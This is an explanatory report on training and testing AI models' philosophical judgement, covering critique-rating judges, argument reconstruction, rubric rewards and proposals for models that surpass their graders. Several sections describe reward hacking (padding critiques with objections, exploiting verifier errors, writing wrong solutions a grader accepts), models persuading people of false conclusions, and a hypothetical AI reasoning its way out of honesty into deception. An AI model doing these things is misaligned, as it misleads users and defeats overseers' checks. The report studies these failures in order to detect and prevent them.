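The researchers conclude that models can judge arguments better than they normally do. This is plausible, because a few hundred ratings are unlikely to teach a model philosophy from scratch. They may have taught Qwen to apply a stricter standard to arguments it already understood. The results give less evidence about whether it can tell a good critique from an excellent one. That ability would matter more if the judge were used to train a model that already wrote decent critiques.

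### What the paraphrase and translation checks rule out

The trained model kept its improvement when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't just memorised particular phrases. On Mandarin translations, it did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits, possibly because the training was too short. On the one split they tested after 12 epochs, its error was almost the same in both languages.

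Rewording the critiques barely changed the untrained model's ratings. If particular phrases had caused it to overrate bad critiques, its ratings should have fallen. The cause must be something the rewording kept, such as a confident tone or the objection itself.

Other shortcuts would still work after both rewording and translation. The judge could have learned to favor long critiques, which are often good in LMCA and usually stay long in Mandarin. It could also have learned to predict the opinions of Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all of the critiques, which would help it on the test set in any language. Comparing the trained judge's ratings with those of other experts would show how much of its improvement depends on her views.

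Small changes to the content would better test whether the judge follows an argument. For example, researchers could change the good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument to claim that the "ought" comes from premise 1 instead of premise 2. The length, tone and structure would stay almost the same, but the objection would be wrong. A judge that followed the argument would lower its rating from near 1 to near 0.

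### Training models to reconstruct arguments

A rating gives a model a single number to learn from. A reconstruction lists every premise of an argument, including the unstated ones, so a model trained on reconstructions might learn to notice assumptions that it would otherwise miss. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, tested this idea. They first built a system that produces reconstructions automatically:

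1. A language model looks for fallacies in the argument.
2. It rewrites the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, and adds any unstated premises.
3. It translates the list into logical formulas. A program checks whether the conclusion follows and removes premises that the proof doesn't need.
4. The model translates the formulas back into English.
5. A judge model checks whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If it isn't, the system tries again.

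(If the argument contains a formal fallacy, the system skips the check in step 3, because a faithful reconstruction should be invalid.)

One of their examples is an argument that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The system's first attempt treated everything that prevents such development as morally alike. The judge model objected that this would include abstinence, which the author didn't have in mind. It also noticed that the conclusion had changed from "we should allow abortion" to "we allow abortion". The final version was roughly:

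1. We allow contraception.
2. Contraception prevents the development of a potential human being.
3. Abortion prevents the development of a potential human being.
4. If both do this, they are relevantly similar.
5. If they are relevantly similar and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion.
6. So we should allow abortion.

The reconstruction makes it easier to see where to object. Many critics would reject line 4, because they think a fetus differs from an egg and a sperm in other ways that matter. Line 5 goes from what we do to what we should do, so someone who thinks we are wrong to allow contraception could reject it. The system marked both lines as implicit.

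Anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. It is harder to represent what the author meant, and the system did this only about as well as GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which won 48.8% of their direct comparisons. However, only 80.8% of GPT-5.2's reconstructions were valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the system and judged the comparisons, which could have biased the results.

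The researchers used the system to reconstruct 2,850 arguments from sources such as debate handbooks, websites and a newspaper column. Models wrote slightly more than half of the arguments. The average reconstruction has eight premises, and about 41% of the premises are unstated in the original.

They then fine-tuned models on the reconstructions and tested them on seven tasks. The table shows scores for three versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model that had only been pretrained. All three were trained on each task, but before that, one was trained on the original arguments and another on the reconstructions. Scores are percentages, either accuracy or F1 depending on the task.

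| Task | No extra training | Arguments first | Reconstructions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better argument (Webis) | 39.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
| Choosing the better argument (UKP) | 92.4 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| Predicting whether a reply changes the author's mind | 53.8 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion adds anything new | 52.0 | 49.9 | 52.5 |
| Finding an unstated premise | 86.5 | 88.3 | 90.8 |
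| Judging answers about US civil procedure | 47.2 | 48.6 | 58.5 |
| Answering logic questions from admission tests | 74.1 | 78.3 | 79.0 |

Reconstructions improved every score, but on some tasks the original arguments helped nearly as much. On the logic questions, for example, the original arguments account for 4.2 points of the 4.9-point gain. The evidence for reconstructions is stronger with the larger Qwen3-8B, because they again improved all seven scores while the original arguments lowered four.

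Developers are more likely to start with a model that already follows instructions. Ryu and colleagues trained two such models on the reconstructions without further training on the tasks, and 11 of the 14 scores improved. One of the exceptions was Qwen3-4B-Instruct's civil procedure score, which fell from 65.4 to about 61.8. Both scores are higher than any civil procedure score in the table, so the largest gain there may partly come from correcting a weakness that ordinary instruction training also corrects.

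None of the seven tasks is about philosophy, but the method seems promising for it, because a model that had to write out line 4 would be less likely to overlook it. Running the trained models on LMCA would show whether they also became better at judging philosophical objections.

### Rewards from a rubric

Ratings and reconstructions give a model examples to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own arguments and needs a reward for each one. Rubric-based reinforcement learning calculates this reward from a list of criteria. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, rubrics also help on tasks with a checkable answer, because they can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

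*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) gives the usual formula for a rubric-based reward. Each criterion has a positive weight if it describes something good and a negative weight if it describes something bad. A judge model, called the verifier, decides which criteria the answer meets. The reward is the total absolute weight of the good criteria the answer meets and the bad ones it avoids, divided by the total absolute weight of all the criteria.

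The table applies this formula to three critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, using a rubric made up for illustration. The third critique is the sentence "This argument is unconvincing."

| Criterion | Weight | Good critique | Bad critique | One-sentence critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that premise 2 brings in the moral content | +3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognises that the argument is valid | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
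| Claims that premise 1 is already a moral claim | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Appeals to authority | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 7/7 = 1.00 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

The rubric ranks the good critique first, but it rewards the one-sentence critique more than the bad one, because a critique that says almost nothing avoids every listed mistake. In a common version of this training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and those with above-average rewards become more likely. If none of the answers included the objection to premise 2, this rubric could teach the model to say as little as possible.

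Whoever writes the rubric also has to know the best objection in advance. An expert can write such a rubric for familiar arguments, but a model would get little credit for an original objection. More general criteria, such as whether the critique attacks a claim the author made, would work for any position, but they would require more philosophical judgment from the verifier.

Rubric training can work well on simpler tasks. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a small model with rubrics for 402 requests that contained complicated instructions. On a separate test, the model did at least as well as before on eight of nine types of instruction, and its answers didn't grow steadily longer. But the largest gain, 4.5 percentage points, was on instructions about punctuation, which is much easier to check than whether an objection succeeds.

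#### When the reward rises but the answers don't improve

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what can go wrong when training a model to answer medical and scientific questions. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models checked the verifiers' decisions but did not influence the training.

At regular intervals, the researchers counted how often the whole panel disagreed with the verifier on criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit.

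| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, more and more of the apparent progress consisted of credit that the answers didn't deserve. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes:

- They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36% of cases).
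- They gave credit for something the answer didn't say but that they could infer or supply themselves (35%).
- They accepted something related to the criterion in place of what it asked for (29%).

All of these could easily happen in philosophy. A verifier might accept a critique's claim that a theory is circular even though the critique never shows every step of the circle, or give credit for an objection to premise 2 just because the critique mentions premise 2.

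A better verifier doesn't fix a bad rubric. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong verifier, the panel compared its answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

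The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something and only about 9% to avoiding mistakes or unwanted content. Nobody changed this balance to test the explanation, and the panel consisted of models, not doctors. But a philosophical rubric could easily have the same fault. If it rewards a critique of utilitarianism for mentioning trolley cases, infinite wellbeing and the separateness of persons, a model can earn credit for all three without turning any of them into an objection.

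### How a critique-writing model could cheat

Exploiting a verifier or rubric in this way is called reward hacking. A model trained to write philosophical critiques could do it by listing many objections. Under LMCA's rubric, adding a bad argument to a good one doesn't lower the product of centrality and strength. This is sensible when experts are rating a critique, but it's a problem when the rating is used as a reward.

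Suppose a model can think of ten objections to a position. Each has an independent 20% chance of refuting it completely, and the model can't tell which ones work. If it gives one objection, the expected product is 0.2. If it gives all ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, so the expected product is about 0.89.

LMCA's overall score takes errors into account, but this may not be enough to discourage lists of objections. Even if the failed objections reduced a successful list's score to 0.5, a list's expected score would be 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.45, more than twice that of a single objection. A single objection would be the better strategy only if a successful list scored below about 0.22. Otherwise, the model would score higher by writing lists without getting any better at recognising good objections, and its readers would have to find the one that works.

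The obvious solution is to allow only one objection per critique. The model then has to choose the best one, which is the ability the developer wants to train. LMCA's single-issue score could help enforce the limit.

The judge can still make mistakes of its own. Suppose the judge, like Opus 4 in the Aunt Dahlia example, gives too much credit to the claim that a premise already contains the conclusion. Many arguments use some of the same words in their premises and conclusion, so the model being trained could make this accusation almost every time. It might write that an argument for utilitarianism "smuggles in" the idea of the good, and that an argument for approval voting "presupposes" a view of fairness. Each critique would mention the right topic and might look reasonable on its own, but a person who read 50 of them would notice the pattern.

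Newer judges may not make this particular mistake, but a model trained on their ratings would tend to learn to exploit whatever mistakes they do make. A judge that overrates only 2% of bad critiques would do well on most tests. But if a model writes 100,000 bad critiques during training, the judge will overrate about 2,000 of them, and training will make similar critiques more common.

### Testing whether the arguments improve

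*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* stops before this stage. The researchers call training a model against their judge the natural next step, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. Nobody can tell from the judge's accuracy on existing critiques how well it would work as a reward model, because the model being trained would start to write different critiques. An experiment to find out could work like this:

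1. Train a model to write critiques that the judge rates highly, and save a copy of it at several points during training.
2. Have every copy write critiques of positions that neither the model nor the judge has seen.
3. Have philosophers rate these critiques without knowing which copy wrote them.

The philosophers shouldn't include the people who rated LMCA. The judge learned from those ratings, so the model might learn to appeal to the same raters' tastes. If the philosophers' ratings rise along with the judge's, the critiques are probably improving. If only the judge's ratings rise, the model is exploiting the judge.

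Saving several copies matters because training may improve a model at first and then make it worse. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the weak verifier for medical questions, the model's score on a separate medical test peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, even though the verifier's rewards had kept rising.

They also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. As training teaches a model to do what the rubric asks, its ordinary answers become more like the answers it gives when it can see the rubric. When the two sets of answers stopped becoming more similar, the panel's scores had usually stopped improving too. This could help researchers decide which copies of the model to show to experts, but it can't replace the experts, because a model can learn to follow a bad rubric.

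The expert ratings would take only about 67 hours in total if two philosophers each rated 200 short critiques at 10 minutes per critique. Training a second model against the untrained judge would show whether LMCA's ratings had made the judge better at training other models.

Even if the experts' ratings rose, the critiques might only have become more convincing, as the answers did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. To guard against this, the researchers could plant a mistake in some of the positions, such as an invalid inference or a wrong claim about what EDT recommends, and count how many critiques identify it.

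## How such training could change a model's behaviour

Training in philosophical judgement is meant to change how a model talks to people as well as how it rates critiques. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether it does, so the benefits below are predictions. There is more evidence about side effects, because researchers have recorded models' philosophical views and found that other kinds of training changed those views.

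### The changes developers would hope for

A model that has learned to look for weak steps in arguments should object more often when a user's request depends on one. Suppose a manager writes, "Free will is an illusion, so nobody deserves a bonus. How should I redesign our pay scheme?" It would be sloppy for the model to redesign the scheme without pointing out that the conclusion needs a further premise about what people deserve, and that the company may have other reasons to pay bonuses, such as keeping its staff.

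To check for an improvement, researchers could test the model on 100 requests that depend on a bad step and 100 similar ones with a sound step in its place. They would need both sets because a model that objected to everything would also object to every bad step. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Objects to the bad step | Objects to the sound step |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 10 |
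| After training, if the model is more careful | 70 | 12 |
| After training, if the model is more quarrelsome | 70 | 50 |

A quarrelsome model catches as many bad steps in an argument as a careful one, but it's no better than it was before training at telling bad steps from sound ones. Some correct objections are also unwelcome, such as a paragraph on the trolley problem when a student has asked for the strongest case for utilitarianism.

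Training should also remove empty hedges, such as the remark that an issue is complex and that people see it differently. A useful hedge states a condition that the answer depends on. For example, in the version of Newcomb's problem with $1,001 in box B, EDT's recommendation depends on the predictor's accuracy. A model should mention this if the question leaves out the accuracy, and otherwise give a plain answer. The training has worked if the empty hedges disappear and conditions like this one remain, but if the conditions disappear too, the model has become overconfident.

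A third hope is that models' answers will be clearer about what an argument does and doesn't show. Alice's case shows that approval voting sometimes gives people a reason to think about how others will vote, but not that any other system is better. Researchers could test for this clarity by asking readers how confident they are in a position before and after reading a model's critique, and comparing the drop with the experts' ratings. Emery Cooper's scores imply that the approval-voting critique should lower a convinced reader's confidence from 100% to about 67%. If readers typically ended at 20%, the critique would be persuading them more than it should.

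### Whether views change with ability

DTBench's 130 attitude questions provide the clearest sign that philosophical views might change along with ability. In the DTBench team's 2024 study, more capable models leaned towards EDT, and the team has found the same pattern in newer models. The table gives the correlation between a model's score on the capability questions and its tendency to reject CDT's answers.

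| Models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.55 |
| All companies | 0.80 |
| All companies except Anthropic | 0.78 |

A correlation of 0.97 doesn't show that learning decision theory turns models against CDT. Among Anthropic's flagship models, the correlation with release date is also 0.97. Anything else that changed steadily from one model to the next, such as the mix of training texts, would fit the data equally well. Some of those texts probably come from online communities that dislike CDT, and other companies may have trained their models on Claude's answers.

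Another possibility is that all models share a bias towards EDT and the more capable ones are just better at working out which answer fits it. The researchers tested this in 2024 by comparing models' answers to attitude and capability questions about the same scenario. A model's general ability still predicted its attitude after they accounted for how well it understood that scenario. This counts against the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the others.

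The attitude scores are also imperfect measures of what a model prefers. Cooper examined the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Sixteen were confounded, like the one about whether an assistant must warn Alice about her program. Cooper thinks EDT and its close relative FDT clearly agree on only 13 of the other 17. A model's answers can also depend on the prompt. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes by default but only one when prompted to ignore the philosophers' consensus.

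Epoch AI includes each model's share of EDT answers in its downloadable data, so outsiders can follow the trend. Researchers could learn more by training one copy of a model on the capability questions and another on an equal number of logic puzzles, then giving both the attitude questions. If only the first copy moved towards EDT, ability would be a much more plausible cause of the trend.

### When training rewards one way of choosing

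Training can change these attitudes without improving a model's philosophical ability. In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on dilemmas in which it faces a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

The model answered each dilemma 16 times, and the researchers graded each answer by its average score against the other 15. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperating answer averages (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15, or about −0.07 points, while a defecting one averages (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15, or about 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more likely, even though the group would earn the most if every answer cooperated.

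The grades depended only on Kimi's choices, but the training also changed its answers to abstract questions. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way.

The new view was not very coherent. After training, Kimi said in 18 of 20 attempts that it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, compared with none before. But it never said that LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma. So rewards can give a model a philosophical opinion without making its related answers consistent with that opinion.

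### A check for unintended damage

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* measured models' philosophical ability and attitudes before and after training that had a different purpose. The researchers wanted models to prefer safe, moderate gains to risky, large ones, because an AI system with bad goals might then accept a payment instead of rebelling. They wrote lists of traits in the first person, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model that could see the list then taught one that couldn't.

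They tried 12 versions of the list and three controls. Two controls described an agent that seeks risk or is indifferent to it. The third described someone who looks after a mineral collection in a small town and did not mention risk.

The table gives each model's average error in rating 747 critiques from LMCA. Lower is better, and the margin of error for each score is about 0.017.

| | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
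|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.355 | 0.318 |
| Risk-averse (12 versions) | 0.341–0.357 | 0.310–0.324 |
| Risk-seeking | 0.352 | 0.314 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.346 | 0.319 |
| Mineral collector | 0.378 | 0.347 |

Training the models to be risk-averse had no measurable effect on how well they judged arguments. The mineral collector became slightly worse on both. Perhaps this training was less successful in general, since the trained models also ended up further from their teacher. Every version rated the same critiques, so comparing errors critique by critique could reveal smaller changes than these margins allow.

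Attitudes changed more. The next table gives the percentage of DTBench attitude answers that agreed with EDT, with the 12 risk-averse versions averaged.

| Model | Before training | Risk-averse | Mineral collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2 | 53.4 | 59.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63.1 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.4 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.0 | 69.4 | 73.1 |

The researchers suggest that a move away from EDT suits a risk-averse agent. If an agent treats its choice as evidence about what many copies of it will do, the separate gambles may average out, which gives it less reason to avoid risk. But the mineral collector also moved away from EDT on three of the four models, and none of its traits involve gambling. Much of the change may come from the training procedure, regardless of the training content.

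More strangely, all four models also became more willing to take a reward now instead of a better one later. Qwen3.8-27B chose the earlier reward in 33% of its answers before the training, and its risk-averse versions did so in 72% on average. The rate for the control, the mineral collector, was 53%, so the fine-tuning procedure may again be partly responsible. A study of philosophical training would need a similar control, or researchers might blame the philosophical training for changes that any fine-tuning would cause.

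### Raters' tastes and the power to persuade

Training on ratings of arguments could also pass on the raters' opinions. Cooper rated the LMCA critique about freedom, which compares two people without legs, much lower than the other three raters did. A model would treat the comparison as weak or strong depending on whose ratings it learned from. In this case, learning to judge the argument is hardly different from learning an opinion about freedom.

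Nobody has measured how much this matters. Researchers could train two copies of a model, each on a different expert's ratings of the same critiques, then ask both about the disputed topics. The experiment seems feasible because Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld have both rated more than 200 of the same critiques, which is not far below the number used in the longer training run for the Qwen judge.

Training a model to argue better may also make it better at persuading people of false conclusions, since someone who can see exactly where an argument fails is well placed to hide the failure. Researchers could test for this by having a model argue for the right answer to some DTBench capability questions and for a wrong answer to others, before and after training. If readers accept more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, the training has helped them. If they accept more of both,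 the training has made the model more persuasive without making its readers better informed.

### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith argues that advanced AI systems will have to do philosophy themselves. For example, a model that knows how to persuade people also needs some idea of when persuasion becomes manipulation. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.

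People learn concepts such as manipulation from familiar cases. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. An AI system that could predict how a person would react to every possible wording would have far more influence than any parent, teacher or advertiser, and would constantly face cases that nobody has thought about. Honesty raises similar problems. For example, a model might write a summary that contains only true sentences while predicting that most readers will draw a false conclusion from it.

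Philosophers can extend concepts to new cases by comparing their intuitions about particular cases with a general principle and revising either until the two fit. The result is called reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith compares this method to generalisation in machine learning, where a model trained on some examples must handle very different ones. The familiar cases are like the training data, and the method helps decide what would count as handling a new case well.

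It would be simpler for the AI to ask people what to do, but Carlsmith gives three reasons why this may not work:

- The situation may be too complicated for people to understand.
- There may be no time to ask.
- The answer may depend on the wording of the question. If the AI knows that one wording will get a yes and another a no, it has to decide which wording is manipulative before it can ask.

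He separates the ability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI will probably have the ability, though it matters whether the ability comes early enough to help with safety work. The harder problem is making sure the AI uses it. A superintelligent system might know exactly how people would extend the concept of manipulation but not care.

LMCA mostly tests whether a model can recognise a good objection when a prompt asks for a rating. A high score doesn't show that the model will raise the objection with a user who would rather not hear it. Current models don't always act on what they know. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more often follows instructions to assert claims that it knows to be false. Training a model to spot false claims more reliably would not fix that.

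Carlsmith therefore wants training examples of philosophy in practice, where someone has to decide how a principle applies to an unfamiliar case. He thinks these would be more useful than the theoretical arguments in most academic papers. LMCA's critiques are more like those papers, since each is a reply to a text and nobody has to act on it.

### Whether human philosophy is worth copying

Carlsmith writes "human-like" instead of "correct" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, people disagree about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and there may be several reasonable ways to extend existing moral ideas to this question. People could still care whether AI extends those ideas in a way they recognise as their own. Different people might extend them differently, and Carlsmith leaves open whose approach an AI should follow.

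For Carlsmith, training a model to do philosophy as people do means training it to do the philosophy they would endorse on reflection, which may differ from what they believe today. For example, someone might reflect on eating meat and conclude that it is wrong. This partly answers the objection that the model will also make people's mistakes.

But reflection can also go wrong. In experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order of the scenarios influenced professional philosophers' moral judgements, and making them stop and think did not reduce the effect. If there are moral truths that people would miss however long they reflected, a human-like AI would probably miss them too. If there are no such truths, it is less clear what the objection means by a mistake, although an AI could still imitate hasty rather than careful reflection.

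This dispute matters less for philosophically sloppy answers than for cases such as the two people without legs, where ratings depend mostly on the raters' intuitions. A sloppy answer that attacks a claim the author never made is mistaken on any plausible account of good philosophy.

Carlsmith also doesn't think AI has to match human philosophy exactly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest in the cases that matter. The most dangerous things an AI could do, such as killing people or escaping its developers' control, are easy to recognise as bad without subtle philosophy.

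### Reasoning out of a commitment

Philosophical skill could nevertheless lead a model to do something plainly bad. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed by something else, and begins to deceive people. The reasoning might go like this:

1. Honesty matters because it benefits people.
2. In this case, a lie would benefit people more.
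3. So it is right to lie in this case.

A model with better judgement would be more likely to notice that premise 1 leaves out other reasons for honesty. For example, people can rely on an honest adviser without checking every statement, and they lose this if the adviser makes exceptions they can't see. But the same judgement would help the model find gaps in arguments *for* honesty, and it might eventually construct a case for lying that neither it nor its developers could refute.

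A model doesn't have to act on an argument just because it can't find the flaw in it. Nearly everyone who can't find the flaw in Zeno's argument that motion is impossible keeps walking. They are more confident that they can walk than that the argument is sound. A model could likewise admit that it can't answer an argument for lying and still tell the truth.

A model that never acts on its reflections will also keep a commitment that really is mistaken. It could partly make up for this by explaining the problem to its developers, who can then decide whether to change the commitment.

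Researchers could give a model arguments for lying, some obviously bad and some difficult, and record how often it finds the flaw and, in a separate task, how often it lies. After good training, the model would find the flaw more often and still almost never lie. Carlsmith also proposes letting models reflect at length on their own principles in a contained setting, to see what conclusions they reach.

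### Improving this skill without improving everything

Cooper and colleagues want to improve conceptual reasoning selectively, so that it arrives earlier relative to dangerous abilities. Suppose ordinary progress would take a year to produce some improvement in conceptual reasoning. If special training produced it now, and increased dangerous abilities by only a month's worth of ordinary progress, conceptual reasoning would gain 11 months on them. If the training increased them by a year's worth, there would be no gain.

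The trend line for the Conceptual Reasoning Index includes only models that were their company's most generally capable at release, so its rise isn't evidence of a gain specific to conceptual reasoning. Carlsmith gives a reason to expect conceptual and general ability to rise together. Philosophy draws on skills from mathematics, law, forecasting and other fields, so training in those fields should improve philosophical ability too. Training in philosophy might also improve ability in those fields, in which case its effect would be less selective than its supporters hope.

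The Qwen judge is the best evidence that selective improvement is possible, since the small dataset that improved its ratings is unlikely to have made it much more capable in general. But the training taught Qwen to give ratings, and someone would still have to check whether it also writes better arguments or gives better advice.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* shows that fine-tuning can change a model's disposition with little effect on its general knowledge. On Gemma-4-31B, the share of risk-averse answers to a set of yes-or-no questions rose from 51% to at least 92% in every risk-averse version. On all four models, average scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. It may be harder to change an ability without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour.

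Some philosophical sloppiness looks more like a bad habit than a lack of ability. Claude Opus 4 noted that premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument only describes a belief, but then failed to use the point. Training might correct such a habit without making the model much more capable at anything else. It would probably do less for a model that loses track of a 20-page argument, because that is a general weakness that would also affect its work in law or programming. Researchers could test this by comparing how much training improves a model's short critiques, where the error is raising a familiar point that doesn't apply, with how much it improves critiques of long essays.

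## Whether graders can train models to surpass them

A model that learned to match its graders perfectly would share their mistakes. This might be good enough for removing sloppy answers, since experts can recognise most of those. But people who hope that AI will answer moral questions on which philosophers have been stuck for centuries need models that do philosophy better than their graders, and no experiment has shown whether this is possible.

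Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, develop AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly. Even if people can't, the writer expects AIs to come closer to the right answers than people do.

### Competence by default

Developers may not need a special method to train philosophical ability. Solving Newcomb's problem didn't help our ancestors reproduce, but evolution still gave people a general ability to reason, which they now use on philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks superintelligent AI might acquire philosophical ability in the same way, especially since developers want models that think clearly.

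The analogy assumes that people have philosophical knowledge they can't check. One of the writer's examples is that the universe is billions of years old and didn't begin five minutes ago with the appearance of age. Another is that logical positivism, which dismissed most unverifiable statements as meaningless, is false, although serious philosophers once believed it.

Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reflection might only make a model's beliefs more coherent. A model that started with a mistaken view of what matters would then keep that view in a more coherent form. Another worry is that a model without experiences might not see what is bad about pain. The writer replies that models pick up many human intuitions from text, and that if consciousness turned out to be necessary, people could build conscious AIs to do the moral reflection.

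The analogy also gives the optimists less support than they want, because evolution produced philosophers who still disagree about free will, and a similar process in AI might stop at a similar point. Test results are also mixed. More capable models are mostly better at judging LMCA's arguments, but models' scores on *MoReBench* were not clearly related to their ability in mathematics or programming.

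Models' current weaknesses don't reliably predict what later models will be able to do. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024), Noichl doubted that models like those of the time could produce interesting philosophy, because they struggled to use familiar argument patterns in new contexts and their simulated debates repeated commonplaces. He suggested using them to map the literature instead, and had GPT-4o help extract 6,059 philosophical positions from 1,025 articles about AI. As an example of models' odd gaps, he mentioned that they couldn't reliably list the European countries that start with Q, although there are none. A few weeks later, he gave the essay to OpenAI's new o1-preview to check for typos, and it pointed out that no such countries exist.

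To test whether philosophical competence comes by default, researchers could train a model only on mathematics and code, save copies along the way, and have each copy rate LMCA's critiques. If later copies are steadily better at rating them, skills from verifiable tasks are carrying over to philosophy.

### Selecting methods that work elsewhere

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, has proposed a way to choose methods of reasoning deliberately. As he explained in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation with a podcast about global problems, it would work roughly like this:

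1. Researchers write down rules of good reasoning in ordinary language. One rule might be to decide in advance what a result would show. Another might be to ask whether an argument would still seem convincing if it favoured the other political side.
2. They train AIs to follow different sets of rules.
3. They find out which sets do best on questions with known answers.
4. They reward an AI for deceiving people while it follows the rules, to see whether the rules prevent this.
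5. They apply the best rules to harder questions, including philosophical ones.

Shulman wants a small, simple set of rules, because a long enough list could contain the answers to the test questions. He argues that rules can make a big difference, citing Registered Reports, which are studies that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. He says perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, whereas Registered Reports seem to replicate about as well as they should.

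Bentham's Bulldog calls a version of this plan arguably the most promising. In it, several superintelligent AIs follow different "epistemic constitutions", which might vary in how much weight they give to intuitions or to a theory's simplicity. People would then trust the constitutions whose AIs did best in mathematics, science and forecasting.

The plan only works if good methods in those fields are also good methods in philosophy. Suppose two constitutions are identical except in ethics, where one relies on intuitions about particular cases and the other on general principles. They might give different answers on whether to push one person in front of a trolley to save five, but no result in physics could show which constitution is better. Shulman's preference for simple rules counts against having a separate rule for ethics. But if ethics does need one, that preference would lead researchers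 to choose the wrong constitution.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that finding the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but replies that a superintelligent AI would at least be free of common human biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem because it is hard to visualise.

Shulman is optimistic for a different reason, which is that moral disputes often involve bad factual claims. People once argued that women should be barred from a profession because they didn't want to enter it, but if that were true, there would have been no need to bar them. An AI selected for accuracy would detect this flaw whatever its moral theory. This is a good argument that the plan would improve moral debate, but it doesn't show that the plan would settle the disagreements that remain once everyone agrees on the facts.

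Shulman also suggests checking whether the chosen rules can handle hard questions with little evidence, such as predicting quantum mechanics from the data available in 1900. There are few tests like this, and they aren't independent. As he points out, correcting a model's predictions about quantum mechanics also gives it a clue about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

As an easier first test, researchers could select the rules that work best in mathematics, check how well they do at forecasting, and then use them to rate LMCA's critiques. If those rules are no better than average at forecasting, there is little reason to trust them in ethics.

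### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder" in which philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not the philosophers agree with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to produce AIs that are somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it.

To train models to write better philosophy than they can, graders must be able to recognise it. Many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work is very good without being able to match it. Shulman says more generally that following a chain of logic can be easier than finding it.

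The graders' advantage also has to persist as the AIs improve. Suppose that philosophers have a skill of 100 on some scale and can recognise work up to 110. If every generation can recognise work 10 points above its own level, skill can keep rising without limit. But if that margin halves with each generation, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and no generation reaches 120. Bentham's Bulldog would find it surprising if the advantage stopped abruptly, but a gradual decline would also make the plan fail.

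There is some evidence outside philosophy that weaker systems oversee stronger ones less successfully as the stronger ones improve. Engels and colleagues found this in all four games they studied, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

The closest test of a single step on the ladder comes from mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on the verdicts of a weaker one. The grader could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that and reached about 73%, surpassing its grader. Its accuracy then fell while its rewards kept rising, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the grader accepted.

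The early rise in accuracy is encouraging, although the judge may only have drawn out an ability that the larger model already had. The later decline is a bigger problem for philosophy, where developers would have no answer key to tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

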